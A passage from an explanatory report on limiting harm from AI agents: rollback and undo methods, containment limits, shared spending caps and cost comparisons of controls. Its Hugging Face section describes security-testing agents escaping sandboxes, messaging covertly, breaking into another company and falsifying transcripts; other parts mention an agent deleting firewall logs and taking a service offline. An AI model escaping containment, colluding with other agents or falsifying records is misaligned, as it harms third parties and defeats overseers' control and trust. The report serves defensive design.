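Many tasks consist of several actions, and a failure halfway through can leave the earlier ones in effect. A database can avoid this with a transaction, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. But transactions work poorly for long tasks, because other users may have to wait for them to finish, and an airline will not normally keep one open while an agent looks for a hotel.

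In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. It divides a long transaction into smaller ones that each take effect immediately and each have a compensating action. For an AI agent, the method works like this:

1. Before each action, record it in a log that survives a crash.
2. Pair it with a compensating action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
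3. Run the action and record the result, including details the compensation will need, such as the booking number.
4. If a later action fails and no retry or alternative works, stop.
5. Run the compensating actions for all completed steps, starting with the latest, and record those too.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent adds a supplier and then places an order with it, the order has to be cancelled before the supplier's record can be deleted.

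*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel for a trip but then cannot rent a car.

| Step | Action | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for €400 | Booked | Cancel for a €50 fee |
| 2 | Book a hotel for €300 | Booked | Cancel free of charge |
| 3 | Rent a car for €150 | No cars available | None needed |

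Normally, the recovery program cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller loses €50. But suppose the hotel's booking system is down and the cancellation fails. Perera and colleagues' published procedure ends the rollback at the first failed compensation and sends the user an error report. The program never tries to cancel the flight, so the traveller still has €700 of bookings for a trip that cannot go ahead as planned.

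If the program instead recorded the failure and continued, cancelling the flight would recover €350. The traveller would still be short the €50 fee and the €300 for the hotel, though a later attempt might recover the €300. The cancellation must be safe to repeat, because the first attempt may have succeeded even though the reply was lost, and repeating it could then issue a second refund by mistake.

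Cancelling the remaining bookings is not always the better choice. A traveller who cannot cancel the hotel may prefer to keep the flight too and take a taxi. When a compensation fails, the agent should therefore ask a person, since the answer depends on what the traveller wants and is rarely needed within seconds. The agent could also have avoided the problem by reserving the car first, because there is nothing to undo if the step most likely to fail comes first and fails.

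### Testing automatic recovery

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems without human help. Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo program reverses them, starting with the latest. In one example, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

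STRATUS is meant to run only commands that it can undo. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, its success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, with each of several language models. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the undo, which lets an agent try a repair, reverse it and try another. However, the tests compared whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the undo.

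The guarantee that a repair leaves the system no worse covers only what the score measures. A command that changes customers' prices might not trigger an alert, in which case STRATUS would keep the change. If a repair makes the problem worse, customers are affected until the undo is complete. The guarantee also assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time, so repairs must run one at a time.

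Perera and colleagues tested the saga method more directly. Their program, RAC, runs alongside an existing agent and logs its tool calls. When a call fails, RAC retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, reverses everything the agent has done. They compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions on recovery, and SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan the whole task and its compensations in advance. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

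| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 82%, 52 s | 82%, 69 s | 97%, 76 s | 97%, 50 s |
| Retail customer service | 90%, 28 s | 91%, 30 s | 98%, 65 s | 100%, 22 s |
| Telecom customer service | 45%, 16 s | Not reported | 100%, 32 s | 99%, 58 s |
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3, 11 s | 3 of 3, 59 s | 1 of 3, 532 s | 3 of 3, 18 s |
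| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3, 3 s | 0 of 3, 43 s | 2 of 3, 202 s | 3 of 3, 58 s |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3, 18 s | 0 of 3, 17 s | 1 of 3, 173 s | 2 of 3, 74 s |

The customer service percentages include cases in which the agent handed the customer over to a person without leaving unwanted effects, so they are not pure recovery rates. RAC also used more tokens than the ordinary agent, with 77,000 instead of 48,000 for airline tasks and 176,000 instead of 49,000 for telecom tasks. Perera and colleagues think the telecom figure is so high because RAC completed nearly all the tasks, while the other systems mostly handed them over.

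The flight bookings are the best test of a saga, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC managed this in two of three runs. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and all the other systems failed every time. They suspect that the model invented facts. In these runs RAC used a language model to find the compensating actions, and there are no results for this task with pairs that a person defined beforehand.

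Three runs per task are too few to estimate how often rollback works. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the other planning tasks, reporting three successes for RAC in one place and one in another. The published code for SagaLLM did not run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it, which may have affected its results. The experiment suggests that a log outside the model helps an agent recover, but a firm could not rely on RAC to cancel its bookings without supervision.

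Compensation can also cause damage. In an extra test without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans after a machine had failed permanently, using 5 million tokens and running about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a live system, each of these might have cancelled a valid order, so a firm should cap the number of compensations just as it caps payments.

RAC reverses all earlier steps even if only one of them is wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested a more selective method for cases in which a user changes their mind midway through a task, such as planning an event. Their program returns to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart, but used 17 per cent more tokens. The quality of the results was about the same (3.07 and 3.17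 on a scale of 1 to 5), while an agent that knew the new request from the start scored 3.79. All the tools were simulated, so the test did not show whether real booking sites would accept the cancellations.

### What an undo cannot restore

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public collections, including the AI Incident Database that Perez used. They found that what people could stop or undo depended on how an organisation had set up the agent as well as on the model. In one case, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Restoring the service did not undo the disruption to customers, and the people affected had never used the agent.

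**Disclosed secrets.** If an agent publishes a password, the disclosure is often compensable, because the firm can replace the password and check whether anyone has used it. Publishing a customer's medical record is not compensable, because deleting the page does not remove the copies that others have made or make readers forget what they read.

Correcting a message helps only if the recipient has not yet acted on it. If an invoice agent wrongly tells a supplier that its contract has ended, and the supplier gives the reserved stock to another customer, a second email an hour later will not bring the stock back.

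An agent's action is harder to undo once other agents have acted on it. Suppose one agent enters a wrong account number in the supplier file and a second agent uses it to pay 40 invoices. Restoring the file corrects the number but does not return the payments. The first agent's log may not include the payments, so a rollback based on that log would appear complete. Restoring the whole database to its earlier state can also erase correct changes that other people and programs have made since.

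A backup offers little protection if the same command deletes both it and the original. The PocketOS backups protected against a damaged database but not against deletion of the volume they belonged to. At least one copy should be stored where the agent's login cannot access it and deleting the original does not delete it.

### Wrong labels

Automatic recovery also relies on somebody classifying each action correctly. RAC classifies a tool as having no side effects if RAC cannot find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless functions, such as printing text on a screen, have no inverse. But under this rule, an email that nobody can recall also counts as harmless. STRATUS instead blocks actions that have no undo, which is safer but prevents some useful work.

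Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that looks for a way back before it lets an agent act. A person first labels each tool by hand as reversible, compensable or irreversible and states how certain the label is. For a compensable action, the score is:

score = confidence in the label × (1 − share lost in compensation)

POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. A booking with a 25 per cent cancellation fee scores at most 0.75, so POLAR would block it whether the ticket cost €80 or €8,000.

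Kang and colleagues ran POLAR with six language models on the same three kinds of customer service that Perera and colleagues used. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. One small model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a stronger model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they show how much blocking disrupts tasks better than they show how much harm it prevents. Kang and colleagues also stress that a documented recovery path does not prove that recovery will work. Someone relying on experience with Railway's dashboard would have labelled volume deletion reversible, but that label would have been wrong for the call the agent made.

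Labels can also affect how much people trust an agent. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible and uses a separate program to check the results on screen. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than with an ordinary chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same executions, so the difference came from what people saw, not how well the agent worked. An incorrect "reversible" label could therefore give users confidence in an undo that doesn't exist. A firm should try each undo on test data before showing users that label.

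### How long the recovery window must be

The recovery window is the time between an action and the moment when its earlier state is lost for good. An undo is possible only if:

recovery window > detection time + repair time

Detection time runs from the action until somebody realises it was wrong. Repair time covers finding the right backup, reaching someone with access and restoring the data. Both count because the backup may expire before staff finish the repair. If a backup expires after 48 hours and restoring from it takes six, a mistake discovered after 45 hours leaves too little time. If staff first cancel the expiry or move the backup somewhere safe, only the time up to that point counts.

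The times below are illustrative.

| Mistake | Recovery window | Detection | Repair | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a live database | 48 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Yes |
| An agent deletes an archive on Friday at 5 p.m., and staff miss it on Monday at 9 a.m. | 48 hours | 64 hours | 1 hour | No, 17 hours short |
| An agent enters wrong amounts, and the firm keeps daily backups for a week | 7 days | 10 days | 4 hours | No, every backup contains the error |
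| An agent adds a wrong payment to the evening run | 6 hours | 16 hours | 5 minutes | No, the bank has sent it |

Wrong entries are harder to catch than deletions because the system keeps working. Each new backup copies the error until no correct version remains.

The average detection time is a poor guide to how long a firm should keep deleted data recoverable. Suppose a firm notices nine in ten wrong deletions after one day and the tenth after 30 days, when it closes its monthly accounts. The average is 3.9 days, but a five-day recovery window would still lose one deletion in ten. The firm should base the window on the slowest cases it wants to be able to recover from, allowing for public holidays and the absence of the only person who can restore a backup.

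An agent's action can also stop being fully reversible before the backup expires. If one agent enters a wrong account number in the supplier file and a second agent pays invoices from that file every hour, the error can be fully undone only until the next payment. The firm therefore has at most an hour to detect it, even if it keeps backups of the file for a year.

To catch mistakes while they can still be undone, a firm can keep copies longer or detect the mistakes sooner. Longer storage costs money and can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. Checking records nightly instead of monthly finds mistakes sooner without extra storage, but someone has to investigate the discrepancies. Neither method gives a person enough time to intervene in an instant transfer, so the check has to come before the payment.

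## How far can containment limit harm that cannot be undone?

Backups cannot recover an instant transfer once a stranger has spent the money, or make a medical record private again once an agent has published it. For such actions, a firm depends on containment, the limits that the surrounding system enforces on what an agent can reach, spend or change. These limits work at machine speed without a supervisor, but most of them only cap the harm. An agent allowed to pay out €5,000 a day can still lose that amount every day.

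### What each limit bounds

| Limit | How it works | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The agent's login works only for certain functions, such as paying listed suppliers | Which systems the agent can use | Misuse of those functions |
| Short-lived credential | The login expires after a set time, such as 15 minutes | How long a stolen or forgotten login works | Anything that happens before it expires |
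| Isolated environment, or sandbox | The agent runs on a separate real or virtual computer with only the files it needs | Which files and programs a mistake can damage | Services that the sandbox shares with other computers |
| Network limit | The network blocks every connection except those to approved addresses | Where the agent can send data | Data sent to an approved address |
| Spending cap | The payment service rejects any payment that would take the total above a set amount | The total loss of money | Wrong payments below the cap |
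| Rate limit | The service accepts only a set number of calls per minute | How fast the harm grows | A single harmful call |
| Automatic cut-off | A program withdraws the agent's access when a specified event occurs | Harm after that event | Earlier harm, and events nobody specified |

Limits on money work together, and the tightest one determines the worst case:

largest loss = the smaller of the spending cap and (payments per minute × minutes of access × largest payment)

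Suppose the payment service accepts four payments a minute of up to €5,000 each, and the invoice agent's login expires after 15 minutes. In that time, the agent could send 60 payments worth up to €300,000. A daily cap of €20,000 would stop it after four payments of €5,000, or about one minute. The expiry would not limit the loss if the agent could renew its own login.

A rate limit also gives people time to react. At four payments a minute, the clerk who needs 35 seconds to halt the agent would lose two or three payments instead of about 350. Narrow credentials can prevent some harm entirely. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a token it had found, and the call would have failed if that token had not permitted deletion.

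### Rules in a prompt and rules in the receiving system

A limit in the agent's prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a payment service enforces its limit whatever the model does. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises "do not rely on prompting alone" and warns that an agent on a long task may lose a rule in its prompt when its software shortens the earlier text to make room.

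The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. An instruction in the prompt might have protected the logs, but the agent could not have deleted them without write access.

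Enforcement does not help if the permissions are too broad. In another invented case from the same guidance, a procurement agent has wide access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and nobody has reviewed that access since the agent started work. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

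### Two agents and one cap

Even agents that follow their instructions perfectly can exceed a shared limit. Suppose a firm tells two agents to spend no more than $10,000 a month between them. They have spent $9,000 this month, and each now has an invoice for $900.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Reads the total of $9,000 | Reads the total of $9,000 | $9,000 |
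| 5 ms | Calculates $9,900, which is within the cap | Calculates $9,900, which is within the cap | $9,000 |
| 10 ms | Pays $900 | | $9,900 |
| 12 ms | | Pays $900 | $10,800 |

Both agents calculated correctly from a total that was correct when they read it. Moving the check to the payment service would not be enough if the service also read the total in one step and recorded the payment in another. With 20 agents in the same position, spending could reach $27,000.

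The service can prevent this by keeping a single total and by checking and booking each payment in one atomic operation, a step during which nothing else can change the total. It processes each request as "add $900 if the result is no more than $10,000". Agent A's request raises the total to $9,900. Agent B's request would raise the total to $10,800, so the service rejects B's request. The cap holds for any number of agents, as long as the service books each payment before the money leaves.

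The firm could instead give each agent $500 of the remaining $1,000. The agents would then need no shared check, but neither could pay its $900 invoice, even though the full $1,000 would cover one of the invoices.

In *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026) build a set of payment rules for banks around an indivisible step. When it commits a payment, the bank checks the agent's current authority, the shared cap and its ability to cover a possible loss. If every check passes, it books the payment and writes a record in the same step.

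A simulation ran two payments of 40 units each through 624 different sequences of events, with a payment cap of 70 or 100 units. In some sequences, the bank withdrew the agent's authority or lowered the cap partway through. Two programs that checked the current state made the same decisions as a separately written reference program in every sequence. A version that reused earlier readings of the available funds decided differently in 188 sequences and ended above the cap in 152. The two programs that checked the current state also ended above the cap in 56 sequences, because the bank had lowered it after approving the payments, and a lower cap blocks new payments without reversing earlier ones.

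The check on possible losses matters most for payments that nobody can recover. Suppose a firm has a general reserve of $6,000 and $4,000 of insurance that covers only fraud by suppliers. It could lose $2,000 through such fraud and $8,000 through a payment to the wrong account. The insurance does not cover the wrong payment, so $2,000 of that loss would be uncovered, even though the firm's funds and its possible losses both total $10,000. In the tests by Kurz and colleagues, a program that simply added up all the funds approved 69 of 576 combinations in which the bank could not have covered every loss.

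### Authority withdrawn before the payment

Time often passes between an agent's check and its payment, and the firm may change its mind during that time. In the main example by Kurz and colleagues, the bank assesses a payment at time 0 and commits it at time 10. If the bank withdraws the agent's authority at time 9, the payment should not go out, even though the assessment was correct at time 0. A system that relies on the earlier approval will still send the payment.

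They tested this and other changes, such as expired evidence and a reduced budget, in 144 simulated cases. The reference program blocked the payment in 123 of them. A program that used outdated information released 23 of those payments, while the programs that rechecked at commitment released none.

Withdrawing authority in this way stops payments quickly and precisely. Once the bank enters the withdrawal in the shared record, no later payment can use that authority, and nobody has to find the server running the agent. But a withdrawal at time 11 would be too late to stop a payment committed at time 10.

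Under the same rules, the bank may rely on a supervisor only if the supervisor can respond within the intervention window; otherwise it holds the payment. Each held payment needs a responsible person and a deadline for review. If the deadline passes, the case goes to someone else, but the payment stays on hold.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kurz and colleagues prove that payments cannot exceed the cap or use withdrawn authority if certain assumptions hold, but each of those assumptions could fail in an ordinary firm.

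| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the check | The agent also has a login for an account at another bank |
| Payments and withdrawals of authority use the same current record | Two data centres keep copies that differ for a second |
| Checking, booking and recording form one step | A developer separates them to make payments faster |
| The cap stays the same | The finance director lowers it after the agents have spent the money |
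| The possible losses and the funds to cover them stay the same | The insurer cancels the policy |

The check also enforces whatever rule it receives, including a wrong one. In one test, researchers reversed the bank's priorities before they reached the program that chose how to handle each payment. The program followed the wrong rule exactly each time, which changed its choice in 96 of 576 cases.

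The guarantee ends once the bank has booked the payment internally. Sending the money is a separate step, and if its confirmation is lost, the bank must keep the amount booked until it knows whether the money was sent. Sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice, and releasing the amount too early could let spending exceed the cap.

All the test cases were artificial, and none involved a language model or a working bank. The same research team wrote the reference program, so it may repeat any mistakes in the rules. The tests therefore support the logic of the method but do not show how reliably a bank could run it.

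### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence that containment can fail comes from OpenAI's July 2026 tests of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to separate them from the internet and from the company's internal systems. They were also meant to be isolated from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

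The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that could download it. Agents used this service to exchange messages, and flaws in it let them reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
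| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
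| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI found that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and downloaded four private code collections.

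Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, but could not tell whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI identified their source on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after one of its teams had seen the first signs.

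OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the managers who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Alerts reached people, but the tests continued or soon resumed. The halt was also slow. OpenAI had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

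OpenAI concludes that a firm needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Suppose two controls each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If both controls rely on the same service, one flaw in it can defeat both, and the rate may be as high as one in 100. OpenAI's shared service gave agents a way around their isolation from both the internet and one another.

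Some narrower limits held. One agent obtained a temporary login for a Hugging Face server and could read information about that server, but the system refused its requests for wider information and stored secrets. Other agents gained much more access with other credentials.

Tasks that agents cannot complete can also push them to break limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The model behind most of the attack had been rewarded for persistence in training, and its agents rarely gave up. A firm can reduce this pressure by giving its agent an acceptable way to stop, such as passing unmatched invoices to a clerk.

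Both reports have limits as evidence. OpenAI was investigating itself. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR also relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. It found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a good reason to store logs where agents cannot change them.

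The incident is weak evidence of how likely an ordinary invoice agent is to escape its sandbox, because these agents were told to exploit software and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. But a firm that relies on a single sandbox should not assume it will hold against the most capable models, and OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

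### What security agencies recommend

The six agencies' joint guidance, published in May 2026 before the break-in, recommends giving each agent a separate identity and the fewest permissions its task requires, and checking those permissions again at every call. Agents should not be able to extend their own permissions, and a program should restrict them automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and ask a person.

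The guidance also suggests that a second agent check new tasks against the firm's policy. If both agents use the same model, they may make the same mistake, so the second agent adds less protection than it seems to. A fixed rule in the payment service is a more independent check.

The strictest advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether simpler automation would do. The invoice agent is a borderline case because a low spending cap reduces the financial risk, but the agent still handles suppliers' bank details. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages, so that a firm learns about the agent's failures while its access is still tightly limited.

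The NCSC published more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents with AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends that firms block network connections by default and allow only those the agent needs. Turner describes a four-level scale for network limits, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the firm's own computers. A similar scale for computing runs from sharing a machine with other programs to using dedicated hardware.

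For credentials, the NCSC suggests an intermediary program that adds the password to an approved request, so the agent never sees the password and cannot copy it into a message or use it elsewhere. The agent can still misuse the requests that the intermediary allows.

The agency also warns that agents may find flaws in their sandboxes, and recommends several layers of isolation, tested regularly. Firms may want to run early trials during office hours, when staff can respond, and should always be able to halt an agent at once.

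Attribution was slow in July, so another recommendation is that firms make their agents easy for outsiders to identify, for example through traceable network addresses. This might have helped Hugging Face trace the activity sooner, although the agents also worked through other people's accounts and servers, which can hide where an action began. Hugging Face's evidence did include the name of an OpenAI server, which helped confirm the connection once the two companies compared their findings.

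Neither set of recommendations measures how much harm the controls prevent. The NCSC describes its advice as temporary and expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A firm can enforce limits only on systems it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share.

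| Setting | Example for the invoice firm | What the firm can limit itself |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | One agent checks invoices and another pays them | Both agents' access, spending and speed |
| Several organisations agree on common rules | The firm's agent orders goods from suppliers' agents on a marketplace | Its own agent; only the marketplace can suspend a supplier's agent |
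| No central authority | The agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | What its own agent sends, accepts and pays |

Reid and colleagues argue that in each successive setting, more of the necessary controls lie outside the firm's reach. Some failures arise from the interaction between agents, and no single organisation can prevent them. Inside one firm, for example, a single payment service can enforce a spending cap by checking and booking every payment. Two firms that want to share a cap must first agree on who keeps the total and whose payments that party may reject.

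In the July incident, similarly, the company that knew about the attack could not shut down the agents. Hugging Face could only close its own security gaps, replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, while OpenAI, which could shut down the agents, did not yet know that they were attacking Hugging Face.

Reid and colleagues draw on research and consultation with industry to offer a framework for deciding who can act on each risk. They mainly advise firms to establish which setting an agent works in before choosing its controls. An invoice agent's setting may change without anyone planning it, for example when a supplier replaces the employee who answers payment queries with its own agent.

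### What containment costs

Every limit will sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose a firm with 1,000 invoices a month has limits that wrongly hold 30 of them, and a clerk needs ten minutes to release each one. The firm also adds or changes 20 suppliers a month and needs 15 minutes to verify each account for the approved list. The two tasks take ten hours a month, which at €40 an hour costs €4,800 a year. The firm recovers that cost if the limits remove a 10 per cent annual risk of losing €48,000.

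Limits can also hinder an emergency response. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and recommends that other firms prepare one in advance.

OpenAI's sandbox had a weak point partly because the agents needed software for their work. After the incident, OpenAI blocked outgoing network access from the research environment, removed the shared service from it and delayed some of its largest training runs. A completely closed sandbox would have been safer, but many tasks could not have run in it.

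The delay is usually small. If checking and booking a payment takes ten milliseconds, a system that keeps one shared total can handle 100 payments a second, which is plenty for an invoice firm but may be too slow for a large bank. Kurz and colleagues report no speed measurements. The delay is more serious if the system breaks down, because the firm must then either stop all payments or let agents pay without a check. The joint guidance favours stopping, so suppliers may have to wait until the system works again.

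Limits also need updating, because suppliers change banks and staff connect new programs. A list that was complete in January may be wrong by June. If updates take too long, employees will be tempted to give the agent broad access to get the work done. OpenAI warns that security gaps often result from several small, seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends that firms use their own AI agents to keep testing whether the limits still work.

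A spending cap does not protect against harms that involve no payments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have taken the same passwords and code with a budget of zero. A firm can limit other quantities, such as how many customer records an agent may open in a day. But a limit of 50 records applies equally to delivery addresses and psychiatric diagnoses, and disclosing even one diagnosis may be irreversible.

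For such data, separating agents' abilities is safer than counting their actions. One agent might read customer files but be unable to send anything outside the firm, while another sends messages but sees only approved text. A person or a program must approve the text that passes between them, and can miss a private detail in an ordinary sentence. If even one disclosure would be unacceptable, the firm has to keep the data away from all agents and leave that part of the work to people.

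## How should an organisation choose among approval, delay, undo and limits?

Every control costs something even when the agent makes no mistake, and every control lets some harm through. A firm can compare controls by adding up both costs for an average action:

expected cost per action = cost of the control + chance of an error × average harm that remains

Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong and each error causes $50,000 of harm. All the figures below are hypothetical.

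| Control | Assumptions | Calculation | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.1% × $50,000 | $50.00 |
| Approval | Staff time and delay cost $5; reviewers miss 30% of errors | $5 + 0.1% × 30% × $50,000 | $20.00 |
| Undo | Backups cost $0.50 and repair 95% of errors at $500 each | $0.50 + 0.1% × (95% × $500 + 5% × $50,000) | $3.48 |
| Undo, for an irreversible action | Backups repair nothing | $0.50 + 0.1% × $50,000 | $50.50 |
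| Limit, for an irreversible action | No error can cost over $5,000; blocked work costs $1 per action | $1 + 0.1% × $5,000 | $6.00 |

Undo is by far the cheapest control for an action that the firm can reverse. For an irreversible action, it adds 50 cents to the cost and prevents nothing, so a limit is better if the work fits under it. A $48,000 invoice exceeds a $5,000 limit, so it still needs approval.

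Adding a second control is not always worth its cost. With the cap in place, errors cost an average of $5 per action. Approval would prevent $3.50 of that but cost $5.

### Where the ranking changes

If r is the share of errors that the firm can repair, undo costs $50.50 − $49.50 × r per action. This is less than the $20 cost of having a person approve each action once r exceeds about 62 per cent.

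Reviewers may also miss more than the assumed 30 per cent of errors. The testers described by Hyrax caught 13.6 per cent of disguised commands. At that rate, approval would cost $48.20, hardly less than having no control. Late in a session they caught 5 per cent, which would raise the cost to $52.50. Reviewers may catch ordinary errors more easily than disguised commands, though.

An automatic check costs much less than a reviewer, but its miss rate is uncertain too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The classifier missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not monitor file edits. A firm should measure the miss rate on its own agent's work before relying on either result.

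If holding an action for an hour costs $0.20, delay is better than approval only when people or programs catch more than 60 per cent of errors during that hour.

The error rate and the size of the harm also affect the ranking:

| Error rate | Harm per error | No control | Approval | Undo | $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.00 | $5.30 | $1.03 | $2.00 |
| 0.01% | $50,000 | $5.00 | $6.50 | $0.80 | $1.50 |
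| 0.1% | $50,000 | $50.00 | $20.00 | $3.48 | $6.00 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $500.00 | $155.00 | $30.25 | $51.00 |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $5,000.00 | $1,505.00 | $250.98 | $6.00 |

Approval is worth its $5 cost only if the expected harm exceeds $7.14 per action. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the cap becomes cheaper than undo once an error costs more than about $100,000, because the 5 per cent of errors that nobody can repair then account for most of the cost. The last row assumes that the cap still blocks only $1 of useful work per action, which is less likely for an agent that handles large sums.

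### An average that hides a ruinous loss

An error rate of one in 1,000 with $50,000 of harm per error has the same expected cost, $50 per action, as a rate of one in 100,000 with $5 million of harm per error. A firm that runs 10,000 actions a year can expect about ten errors in the first case and can budget $500,000 for them. In the second case, it will probably see no errors in a given year, but it has a 9.5 per cent chance of losing $5 million or more. If it has only $2 million in reserves, that loss would bankrupt it.

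Over ten years, the chance of such a loss is 63 per cent with no control, 26 per cent with approval and 5 per cent with undo. A cap removes the risk as long as the cap holds. The firm should therefore rule out every control that still allows a loss it could not survive, then choose the cheapest of the rest.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Expected costs can also mislead when the firm is about to learn something. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) studied this problem in decisions about land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government could preserve the forests and still build the road later, but it could not get them back once it had built the road.

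Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive. Deletion would save $100 in storage this quarter and $900 afterwards. There is a 5 per cent chance that an audit next quarter will require the archive, and not having it would then cost $15,000.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $100 + $900 − 5% × $15,000 | $250 |
| Keep for a quarter, then delete whatever the audit requires | $900 − 5% × $15,000 | $150 |
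| Keep for a quarter, then delete only if the audit does not need it | 95% × $900 | $855 |

A firm that compares only the first two rows will delete the archive now. It overlooks the third choice, which is worth $605 more than immediate deletion. The difference between the last two rows, $705, is the option value, or the value of being able to use the new information:

option value = average value of the best choice after learning − value of the choice that looks best now

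Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always stick with the original choice. This holds even for people who don't dislike risk. Henry proved that decision-makers who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about averages. Soft deletion gives the firm this option and needs only a little storage.

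The argument holds only if the firm learns something by waiting. If the audit would reveal nothing about the archive, another quarter's storage would be wasted. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. But a firm may have to let its agent pay some of a new supplier's invoices to find out whether it can handle them. The firm would then learn more from a few small payments under a tight cap than from waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for waiting holds widely but can fail, for example when the decision-maker strongly prefers steady benefits over time.

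### When waiting causes the harm

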